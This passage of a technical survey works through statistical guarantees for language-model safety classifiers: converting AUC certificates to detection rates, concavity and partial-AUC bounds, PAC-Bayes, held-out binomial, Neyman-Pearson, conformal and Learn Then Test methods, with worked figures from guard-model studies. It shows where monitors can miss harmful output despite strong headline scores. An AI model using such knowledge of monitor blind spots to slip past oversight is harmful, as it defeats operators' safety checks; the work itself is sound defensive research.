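Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the AUC guarantees nothing about detection at that false-alarm rate.

This formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. The worst-case curve rises straight up from the origin to a height of $1-\varepsilon/\alpha$, stays flat as far as $\alpha$, and jumps to 1 immediately afterwards. The region above it is a rectangle of width $\alpha$ and height $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so its area is exactly $\varepsilon$. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that any curve that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right without falling is the ROC curve of some score on some data, and this includes the worst-case curve.

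Such a curve could arise if 1.1% of harmless exchanges were security questions that closely resemble attacks. Suppose the classifier scores all of these questions above every harmful exchange, and every harmful exchange above the other harmless ones. Its AUC is then 0.989, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it catches no harmful exchanges.

### A better bound for concave curves

In that example, the items with the highest scores are all harmless. If we assume that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, we rule this out and get a better bound. The slope of the curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that score among harmful items divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when the probability of harm never falls as the score rises.

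A concave curve that passes through the point $(\alpha, d)$ lies on or below some straight line through that point. If the line has slope $m$, the area missing above the curve is at least that of the triangle between the line, the vertical axis and the top of the plot:

$$\frac{(1-d+\alpha m)^2}{2m}$$

This is smallest when $m = (1-d)/\alpha$, where it equals $2\alpha(1-d)$. Since the missing area is at most $\varepsilon$, it follows that $d \ge 1-\varepsilon/(2\alpha)$. But the line must not cross the vertical axis below zero, because detection rates can't be negative, and with this slope that requires $d \ge 1/2$. For a smaller $d$, the best available line passes through the origin, and the triangle has area $\alpha/(2d)$. Altogether,

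$$d \ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } \varepsilon \le \alpha, \qquad d \ge \frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\ \text{ if } \varepsilon \ge \alpha$$

These bounds are also the best possible. When $\varepsilon\ge\alpha$, the worst concave curve is a straight line from the origin that reaches 1 at a false-alarm rate of $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon\le\alpha$, the worst curve starts at a height of $1-\varepsilon/\alpha$ and rises in a straight line to 1 at a false-alarm rate of $2\alpha$.

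### What a normal model adds

Textbook conversions from AUC to detection rate often assume that the scores of harmful and harmless items both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the two averages are $\mu$ standard deviations apart, the formulas in Gneiting and Vogel reduce to

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad T(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)$$

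where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. An AUC of 0.99 means $\mu = 3.29$, which gives a detection rate of 83% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table compares this model with the two guarantees.

| AUC | False-alarm rate | Guaranteed for any curve | Guaranteed if concave | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
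| 0.99 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

An AUC of 0.99 implies a detection rate of 0%, 5% or 58% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, depending on the assumed shape of the ROC curve. A PAC-Bayes bound on AUC provides no information about that shape.

Even when harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed, the detection rate for a given AUC depends on their standard deviations. At an AUC of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is 16% if the standard deviation of the harmless scores is twice that of the harmful ones, and 85% if it is half.

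The equal-spread model can still be a good guess. Alfano and colleagues' cybersecurity classifier has an AUC of 0.962 and a measured false-alarm rate of 2.00%. From these figures, the model predicts a detection rate of 67.6%, which is the rate they measured. The general bound guarantees nothing for this classifier, and the concave bound guarantees a detection rate of at least 26%.

The model's predictions are also fairly close in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests guard models on robot instructions whose harm is only implied. The thresholds were set so that one of 71 harmless instructions, or 1.4%, was flagged. On the hardest of three sets of harmful instructions, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.84 and flagged 27%, where the model predicts 21%. On the middle set, it had an AUC of 0.98 and flagged 84%, where the model predicts 76%. This comparison is rough because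 the AUCs come from a different set of harmless instructions than the false-alarm rate, and one flag in 71 is too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

### When a curve is concave

The ideal score always has a concave ROC curve. Clémençon and colleagues show that the best possible ranking orders items by their true probability of harm. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) shows that scoring by the likelihood ratio gives a concave curve for any two distributions. A learned score only approximates this ideal, and nothing in a guard model's training guarantees that it ranks the highest-scoring items correctly.

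Published figures are sometimes enough to show that a measured curve is not concave. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line from the origin to any of its points, so its average height up to a false-alarm rate of 10% is at least half its height at 10%. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,195 user requests and 4,338 responses, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model. They prompted it to classify content and used the probability of a "violating" verdict as its score. It caught 78.6% of harmful responses at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. If its curve were concave, its average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% would be at least 39.3%, but it was 34.2%.

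Gneiting and Vogel note that noise typically makes curves measured on samples non-concave, but it is an unlikely explanation here because the sample had 1,040 harmful and 3,298 harmless responses. Ovalle and colleagues observe that the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a confident false alarm can score as high as a real violation. They also counted a missing verdict on a harmless item as a false alarm, which may have contributed.

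An operator can make an ROC curve concave by mixing thresholds at random. If one threshold catches all harmful output at a false-alarm rate of 2%, then acting on a random half of its flags catches 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Another method merges neighbouring ranges of scores wherever the higher range contains a smaller share of harmful items than the lower one. Both methods require knowing how the detection and false-alarm rates vary with the threshold. An AUC certificate doesn't include this information, so the operator would have to estimate it from labelled data.

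### One certificate worked through

In a favourable case, a developer has 1,000 harmful items and at least as many harmless ones. The classifier ranks every harmful item above every harmless one, so on this sample it can catch all the harmful items with no false alarms. The complexity term is 100 bits, or 69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is tiny for a neural network. It corresponds to choosing the deployed classifier from $2^{100}$ equally weighted candidates.

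With no misranked pairs, the kl in the AUC theorem of Ralaivola and colleagues simplifies to $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{1000}\left[69.3 + \ln\frac{1001}{0.05}\right] = 0.0792$$

so $\varepsilon = 0.076$ and the certified AUC is about 0.924. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this guarantees nothing in general. If the ROC curve is concave, it guarantees a detection rate of $0.01/(2\times 0.076)$, or about 7%.

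To guarantee 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% without assuming concavity, the developer needs $\varepsilon \le 0.001$. With the same complexity term and still no misranked pair, that takes about 84,000 harmful items and at least as many harmless ones. Ovalle and colleagues had 60,361 labelled records, harmful and harmless combined, for training their own guard model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the requirement rises to about 860,000 harmful items. Assuming concavity would roughly halve both numbers of harmful items.

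Even with a complexity term of zero, as when the developer finishes the classifier before drawing the sample, the AUC theorem would require about 12,400 harmful items to guarantee 90% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Converting AUC to a detection rate itself requires a large sample, because the guarantee must hold even if all the ranking errors involve the 1% of harmless items with the highest scores.

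More data also can't raise the guarantee above what the classifier's true AUC allows. Even if a developer knew that the true AUC was exactly 0.998, the general bound would guarantee only 80% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For an AUC of 0.962, like the cybersecurity classifier's, it would guarantee nothing at that rate, however large the sample.

The operator also has to find the threshold at which the true false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, because the conversions apply at that threshold and an AUC certificate doesn't identify it. The operator can estimate it from harmless traffic, which is plentiful, but the estimate will usually be slightly too high or too low. If the chosen threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 0.8% instead of 1%, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees 87.5% detection instead of 90%.

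If a certificate covers the average AUC of many randomly drawn scorers, the same formulas give a lower limit on their average detection rate, provided that each scorer's threshold is set separately to give a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$.

### AUC for comparing models

A defender of AUC could reply that it is meant for comparing models, and that it helps that AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A developer who doesn't yet know what false-alarm rate each customer will accept can report one number for all of them. AUC also stays the same when the prevalence changes, or when someone rescales the scores without changing their order. And if one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the model with the higher AUC is the better choice at every false-alarm rate.

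But ROC curves often cross. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) gives a small example with four positive items and five negative ones. The first scorer has an AUC of 0.70 and the second has 0.60. Whether zero or one false alarm is allowed, the first catches one of the four positives and the second catches two. The second scorer has the lower AUC because it ranks its other two positives near the bottom, which doesn't matter to an operator who can't set the threshold that low.

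AUC is also insensitive to the detection rate at very low false-alarm rates. If one model catches everything at false-alarm rates between 0 and 1%, and an otherwise identical model catches nothing there, their AUCs differ by at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook in a table of results. According to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), antivirus vendors commonly compare detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate instead.

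F1 scores can mislead in a similar way. Ovalle and colleagues found nearly equal F1 scores on user requests for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (88.5%) and their own model, Iris Content Guard (88.8%). When each model could flag at most 10% of harmless requests, DeepSeek caught 87.3% of the harmful ones and Iris Content Guard caught 88.6%. At a 5% limit, DeepSeek caught only 46.6%, while Iris Content Guard caught 78.6%.

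Certificates are even less suitable for comparing models. A certified AUC is a lower limit, so a model certified at 0.92 may be better than one certified at 0.95. Its certificate may be lower only because its bound had a larger complexity term or used a smaller sample.

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC measures only the part of the ROC curve that the operator might use. For false-alarm rates from 0 to $\alpha$, it is the average detection rate over that range:

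$$\mathrm{pAUC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha T(u)\,du$$

Since the detection rate never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, its value at $\alpha$ is at least this average. A certified partial AUC of 0.90 up to a false-alarm rate of 1% would therefore meet the operator's requirement, with no need to assume that the ROC curve is concave.

The partial AUC's range of false-alarm rates has to match the operator's limit. Ovalle and colleagues report partial AUCs for false-alarm rates up to 10%. On user requests, two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, score 0.479 and 0.476, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, GLM catches more harmful requests (51.2% against 46.6%). Iris Content Guard's partial AUC of 0.728 guarantees a detection rate of at least 72.8% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, where the measured detection rate was 88.6%. At 5%, the worst-case argument used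 for the full AUC guarantees only $1-2\times(1-0.728)$, or about 46%, where the measured detection rate was 78.6%.

Partial AUC is harder to bound than full AUC. Full AUC averages over all harmful-harmless pairs, and each pair's contribution depends only on the scores of its two items. Partial AUC counts a pair only if its harmless item scores in the top share $\alpha$ of harmless items, which depends on the scores of all the other harmless items. The contributions of pairs with no item in common are therefore no longer independent, so the colouring argument of Ralaivola and colleagues doesn't apply directly.

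Narasimhan and Agarwal proved a bound on the partial AUC of every scorer in a class at once. With $\ell^+$ harmful and $\ell^-$ harmless items, the true value of one minus partial AUC exceeds the sample value by at most

$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{v\ln \ell^+ + \ln(1/\delta)}{\ell^+}} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{v\ln \ell^- + \ln(1/\delta)}{\ell^-}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many ways the class can split a set of items by thresholding its scores, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The factor $1/\alpha$, which is 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, multiplies only the term for harmless items, so the developer can compensate by collecting more harmless data. This suits rare harms much better than converting a bound on full AUC.

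Later work covers surrogate losses, which are smooth substitutes for counting misranked pairs that make training easier. *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (2014) gives a bound for linear scorers whose gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. The December 2025 paper *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* improves the rate, with an extra term of order

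$$\frac{1}{\ell^+} + \frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell^-}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. With 1,000 harmful items, a million harmless ones and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this expression equals 0.0011. The corresponding expression with square roots, $1/\sqrt{\ell^+} + 1/(\alpha\sqrt{\ell^-})$, equals 0.13. The improvement comes from local Rademacher complexity, which measures the richness of only those scorers that do well on the sample. In return, the bound multiplies the sample loss by a factor above 1.

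This still doesn't give a usable certificate for a guard model. The hidden factors depend on the richness of the class of scorers, and for a neural network they grow with the number of parameters. The squared surrogate loss can also be high even when the ranking is perfect. For scores between 0 and 1, the loss on each pair is $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the harmful item's score minus the harmless item's. A correctly ranked pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore has a loss of 0.64.

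None of these bounds is PAC-Bayesian, and nobody seems to have published a PAC-Bayes bound on partial AUC. The closest results concern conditional value at risk, which is the average of the largest losses. *When AUC meets DRO* (2022) uses this average to optimise partial AUC. Each harmful item's largest ranking losses come from the highest-scoring harmless items. Averaging the top fraction $\alpha$ of each harmful item's losses, and then averaging over harmful items, therefore gives one minus partial AUC.

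Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, restate an earlier PAC-Bayes bound on conditional value at risk by Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues. If all $m$ losses in the sample are zero, it limits the average of the worst share $\alpha$ to

$$\frac{5.4}{\alpha m}\,\big(\ln(2k/\delta) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big)$$

where $k$ is the base-2 logarithm of $m/\alpha$, rounded up to a whole number. With a million items, a complexity term of 69 nats, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.04. All its constants are explicit, unlike those in the partial AUC bounds. Atbir and colleagues extend such guarantees to groups of items and to a single classifier drawn from the posterior. But these results assume that each loss comes from one independent item, so applying them to partial AUC would require a new argument for losses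 computed on overlapping pairs.

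## Bounds that address the detection rate directly

A guarantee on the detection rate doesn't require a bound on AUC. Once a scorer has a threshold, it either flags an item or doesn't, so a developer can bound the miss rate using harmful items alone and the false-alarm rate using harmless items alone, without pairing the two.

### One PAC-Bayes bound for each class

Treat the scorer and its threshold together as the classifier. The number of misses on $\ell^+$ independent harmful items then has a binomial distribution, so the original PAC-Bayes proof works without any colouring. With confidence $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

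$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat e_Q^{\,\mathrm{miss}}\,\middle\|\,e_Q^{\,\mathrm{miss}}\right) \le \frac{1}{\ell^+}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{\ell^+ + 1}{\delta}\right]$$

where the two quantities on the left are the miss rates on the sample and on the whole source. The same inequality holds for the false-alarm rate, with the number of harmless items $\ell^-$ in place of $\ell^+$.

Suppose again that the complexity term is 100 bits (69.3 nats), $\delta$ is 0.05 and the classifier makes no errors on the sample. With 750 harmful items, the right-hand side is $(69.3 + 9.6)/750 = 0.105$, which guarantees a miss rate of at most 10%. With 8,100 harmless items, it is $(69.3+12.0)/8100 = 0.0100$, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Guaranteeing the same performance through AUC took about 84,000 harmful items. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least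 90% confidence. Setting $\delta$ to 0.025 for each raises the joint confidence to at least 95% and requires only slightly more data, about 756 harmful and 8,160 harmless items.

The prior now covers pairs of a scorer and a threshold. The developer may choose the threshold after seeing the data, but this choice adds to the complexity term. Picking one of 1,024 thresholds that are equally likely under the prior uses 10 of the 100 bits. Those 10 bits account for about 67 of the 750 harmful items and 700 of the 8,100 harmless ones.

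A bound on the overall error rate would not guarantee detection, because at a prevalence of one in 10,000, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.01%. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) addressed a similar problem in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They trained neural networks to predict when a drone would hit an obstacle or a robot arm would fail to grasp an object. Even with unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest overall error can perform badly, depending on the balance of successes and failures. They therefore derived separate PAC-Bayes bounds for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and these bounds came close to the measured rates. They counted each run as a single item because successive camera images from one run are not independent. An operator could count each conversation as a single item for the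 same reason.

### All error rates in one statement

Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, bound all the error probabilities together. The developer first sorts the possible outcomes into $M$ types. For a harmful-output classifier, these could be a miss, a false alarm and a correct decision. The sample gives a vector of $M$ proportions, $\hat{\mathbf r}_Q$, and the unknown true probabilities form a second vector, $\mathbf r_Q$. With confidence $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

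$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat r_j \ln\frac{\hat r_j}{r_j} \le \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{\xi(m,M)}{\delta}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two vectors, which reduces to kl when there are only two types. The proof has the same three steps as before, but the counts of the $M$ outcomes follow a multinomial distribution instead of a binomial one. The factor $\xi$ has an explicit formula. For 10,000 items, going from two types to three adds only about 4.4 nats.

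The inequality confines the true vector to a region around the measured one. An operator who weights a miss 10 times as heavily as a false alarm can bound the total weighted loss by searching that region for its highest value. If an incident later leads the operator to weight a miss 1,000 times as heavily, the operator repeats the search with the new weights. The region doesn't depend on the weights, so the bounds for every possible weighting hold together at the same confidence level. A standard PAC-Bayes bound on a single weighted loss covers only the weights the developer chose in advance.

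When the sample contains no errors, the region limits the sum of the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm to at most $1-e^{-B}$, where $B$ is the right-hand side of the inequality. Two separate bounds would allow both probabilities to reach their limits at once.

These are shares of all traffic, though, so the developer must divide the miss probability by the prevalence to get a miss rate. The developer can fix the prevalence by sampling at random, for example by drawing each item from the harmful collection with probability 1/11 and from the harmless one otherwise. With 100 bits and no errors, about 8,900 such items, about 810 of them harmful, are enough to certify a miss rate of at most 10% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence that both hold. The two separate bounds need almost the same total number of items.

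Adams and colleagues also found little difference in tightness in their experiments. They trained small neural networks on two-class versions of a handwritten-digit dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, treating one kind of error as three times as costly as the other. The certified average costs were 0.264 for digits and 0.838 for skin lesions, out of a possible 3. The region left by their joint bound was smaller than the region left by separate bounds on each error type for digits (0.0025 against 0.0028), but slightly larger for skin lesions (0.0012 against 0.0011). Separate bounds on every error type also cover all weightings, so an operator who cares only about misses and false alarms gains little from the joint bound. It is more useful when there are many error types, such as confusions among Llama Guard's fourteen categories of harm.

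The earlier *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) bounds the distance between a table of class-by-class error rates and the same table estimated from a sample. The distance is the operator norm of their difference, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. With two classes, this is the larger of the gaps in the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Adams and colleagues note that with more classes, limits on individual errors are hard to recover from the norm. Atbir and colleagues instead bound a weighted average of subgroup risks, using the least favourable weights within set limits. If the subgroups were attack styles, such a bound could limit how badly the classifier does on the styles it handles worst, as long as the sample contains them.

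### Counting errors on held-out items

The bounds so far allow the developer to train the classifier and certify it on the same data. If the developer instead sets aside some labelled items and uses them neither for training nor for choosing the threshold, no complexity term is needed. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give the sharpest bound of this kind. If the classifier makes $k$ errors on $n$ held-out items, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true error rate is at most

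$$\max\left\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\right\}$$

This bound is the highest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of at least $\delta$. It is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

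With no errors, the condition becomes $(1-p)^n \ge \delta$. Since $0.9^{29} = 0.047$, 29 harmful items with no misses certify a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Similarly, $0.99^{299} = 0.0495$, so 299 harmless items with no false alarms certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The requirement grows as errors appear:

| Errors observed | Harmful items needed to certify a miss rate of at most 10% | Harmless items needed to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1% |
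|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 167 | 1,693 |

The number of harmful items needed to certify a limit on the miss rate depends mostly on how close the classifier's own miss rate is to that limit. Llama Guard 3 missed 6.9% of the harmful responses in Meta's English test. If it missed the same share of a held-out set, about 275 harmful items would be enough to certify a miss rate of at most 10%. If it missed 8%, about 640 would be needed, and if it missed 10% or more, no number would be enough.

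A PAC-Bayes bound is looser even when its complexity term is zero. The version used above would then still need 69 harmful items and 984 harmless ones with no errors, because of the $\ln((n+1)/\delta)$ term. Foong and colleagues examined whether a better PAC-Bayes bound could close this gap. They generated artificial classification tasks with 30 or 60 data points and optimised the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound itself. The resulting bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a common but looser held-out bound. The binomial bound still gave better guarantees than either.

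The binomial bound requires the classifier and threshold to be fixed before the misses are counted. If a developer sees three misses, lowers the threshold and counts again on the same items, the second count no longer supports the stated confidence.

### Choosing the threshold under a cap on false alarms

The developer also needs data to decide where to put the threshold. Neyman-Pearson classification chooses it to minimise the miss rate while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a cap $\alpha$. The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a share $\alpha$ of sampled harmless items. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a cap of 5%. The true false-alarm rate was above the cap in about half of them, and cross-validation did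 no better.

Their solution is to leave a safety margin of exactly the right size. The developer sorts the scores of $n$ harmless items that were not used in training and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest. The true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if this score falls below the point that a share $1-\alpha$ of all harmless scores lie under. For that to happen, no more than $n-k$ of the $n$ scores can lie at or above the point, which has probability at most

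$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The rule uses the smallest $k$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$. With a cap of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, it needs at least 299 harmless items, as in the table above. With exactly 299, the threshold is the highest of their scores. With 1,000 items, the rule allows four scores above the threshold, and with 10,000 it allows 83.

A larger sample of harmless items improves detection because the rule needs less of a margin below the 1% false-alarm limit. In the previous section's normal model with an AUC of 0.99, the detection rate is 83% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. With 299 harmless items, the rule gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.33%, at which the model's detection rate is only 72%. The detection rate rises to 76% with 1,000 items and 82% with 10,000. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so enlarging the sample is an easy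 way to catch more harmful output.

The rule doesn't guarantee any detection rate. But it uses no harmful items to set the threshold, so the developer can then count misses on held-out harmful items and apply the binomial bound. For example, if a developer sets the threshold with 1,000 harmless items and then finds 10 misses among 167 harmful ones, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% and the detection rate is at least 90%, each with 95% confidence.

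The same rule can cap the miss rate instead, but the number of harmful items then limits what it can guarantee. Tong and colleagues applied it to historical data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. Their analysis suggested that a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) could keep its miss rate below 20%, with 90% confidence, if users accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

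*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to data in the form of multi-dimensional arrays. The method assumes the labels are right. If some items labelled harmless are really harmful, their high scores push the threshold up, and the classifier misses more harmful items than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower threshold. The probability of exceeding the cap is then at most $\delta$ plus terms that vanish as the samples grow.

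### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee from fewer items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, cover any bounded loss that can only fall as the classifier becomes more cautious. To keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$ with $n$ labelled harmful items, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

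With 29 harmful items and $\alpha = 0.1$, this allows two misses, so the threshold goes just below the third-lowest score. A new harmful item is equally likely to take any of the 30 places in the combined ranking, and the classifier misses it only if it takes one of the lowest three. The chance of a miss is therefore 3/30, or 10%. The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the items is equally likely, which is slightly weaker than assuming i.i.d. data.

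The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 29 items and two misses, the true miss rate is above 10% in about 43% of draws. A larger calibration set brings the miss rate closer to 10%, but the rate still exceeds 10% nearly half the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a model that outlines polyps in medical images, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. An operator who deploys a single threshold will usually want a high-probability guarantee instead. This is partly why Farid and colleagues chose PAC-Bayes over conformal prediction, the method that conformal risk control extends.

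Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on safety monitors. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a conversation's safety score falls below a threshold, and the guarantee covers the whole conversation. They capped the false-alarm rate, and it stayed within the cap on two datasets of harmful exchanges. Detection depended on the scorer. A model trained for one of the datasets detected nearly all harmful sequences, while Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations between human testers and a chatbot. They also capped the miss rate when monitoring for errors in mathematical reasoning. That cap held too, but false alarms were frequent when it was set low.

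In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stricter cap on false alarms lowers the detection rate for malicious email. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, conformal calibration cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The language models they prompted gave only 10 or 11 distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

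The original method can fail badly for quantities that may rise or fall as the threshold increases, such as precision. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to these quantities, provided that adding one more item would barely change the chosen threshold. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the original method but still requires the trained model to stay fixed during calibration.

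### Learn Then Test

Conformal risk control caps one rate at a time, but the operator wants to cap two. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles several caps at once by choosing the threshold through a series of statistical tests. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then tests the null hypothesis that each one breaks at least one cap.

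If a candidate has $k$ misses among $n$ harmful items, the p-value for the miss rate is the probability of $k$ or fewer misses when the true rate is exactly 10%. The p-value for false alarms works the same way, and the candidate's p-value is the larger of the two. When only one candidate is tested, it passes if its p-value is at most 0.05. For example, it passes if it makes no errors on 29 harmful and 299 harmless items. The 95% confidence applies to both caps together, because a candidate that breaks either cap must still pass the test for that cap, which happens at most 5% of the time.

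With several candidates, the developer has to allow for the extra chances of a false pass. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 thresholds, a candidate with no errors then needs 73 harmful and 757 harmless items to pass. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the need for extra items. The developer tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The highest threshold breaks the cap on misses and the lowest breaks the cap on false alarms, so testing would stop immediately if it began at either end. A sensible starting point is a threshold in between that did well on the training data.

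The developer can use any threshold that passes, including the one that looks best on the calibration data. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. In one experiment, the team capped two error rates of an image classifier, using 8,000 calibration images and a $\delta$ of 10%. At least one error rate exceeded its cap in about 10% of 1,000 random splits, which matches the chosen $\delta$.

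### The routes compared

The table shows what each route needs to certify a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, for a classifier that makes no errors on the certification data. It uses $\delta = 0.05$ and, for the PAC-Bayes bounds, a complexity term of 100 bits.

| Route | What it certifies | Labelled items needed | Can reuse training data? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
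| PAC-Bayes on AUC | Detection rate, by conversion from AUC | 84,000 harmful, at least as many harmless | Yes | I.i.d. items in each class; prior fixed in advance; a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 1% |
| PAC-Bayes for each class | Miss rate and false-alarm rate, separately | 750 harmful, 8,100 harmless | Yes | I.i.d. items in each class; prior fixed in advance |
| Multiple-error PAC-Bayes | All error probabilities together | 8,900 in total, about 810 harmful | Yes | I.i.d. items from a mix with known prevalence; prior fixed in advance |
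| Held-out binomial bound | Miss rate and false-alarm rate, separately | 29 harmful, 299 harmless | No | I.i.d. items in each class; fixed classifier and threshold |
| Neyman-Pearson rule | False-alarm rate at the chosen threshold | 299 harmless | No | I.i.d. harmless items; fixed scorer |
| Conformal risk control | One rate, averaged over calibration sets | 9 harmful or 99 harmless | No | Exchangeable items; fixed scorer; loss that moves one way with the threshold |
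| Learn Then Test | Both rates together at the chosen threshold | 29 harmful and 299 harmless for one candidate; 73 and 757 for 100 | No | I.i.d. items in each class; fixed scorer; candidates listed in advance |

Held-out methods are clearly better for a developer who can spare a few hundred labelled items, and they work for a classifier of any size. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when harmful examples are so scarce that holding some out would make the classifier noticeably worse. Lamb and colleagues give this as a reason for certifying guard models on their training data.

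But the saving requires the learned part of the classifier to be very simple. With 150 harmful items and no misses, the PAC-Bayes bound certifies 90% detection only if the complexity term is at most 11 bits. With 300 items, the limit is 33 bits. A developer with 150 harmful items could instead hold out 29 and train on the other 121, with no limit on complexity.

PAC-Bayes can also help explain why a classifier generalises. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a simple classifier a better certificate than a complicated one with the same error count, whereas a held-out bound gives both the same certificate because it depends only on the number of items and the number of errors. If a developer fine-tunes a guard model with a change that takes only 100 bits to describe, and the model then raises no false alarms on 8,100 harmless training items, the simplicity of that change is enough to explain why false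 alarms will also be rare on new items from the same source.

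## Certificates computed for language-model safety classifiers

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five guard models on four safety benchmarks, using changes of fewer than 100 bits, and computed PAC-Bayes certificates from the same data they had trained on. Some of the certificates bound the error rate, and the others bound the Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). None of them covers AUC, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate.

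### Earlier certificates for language models

When the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the complexity term depends only on that model's prior probability. One general-purpose prior halves this probability for every extra bit needed to describe the model. The complexity term is then roughly the description's length in bits times $\ln 2$.

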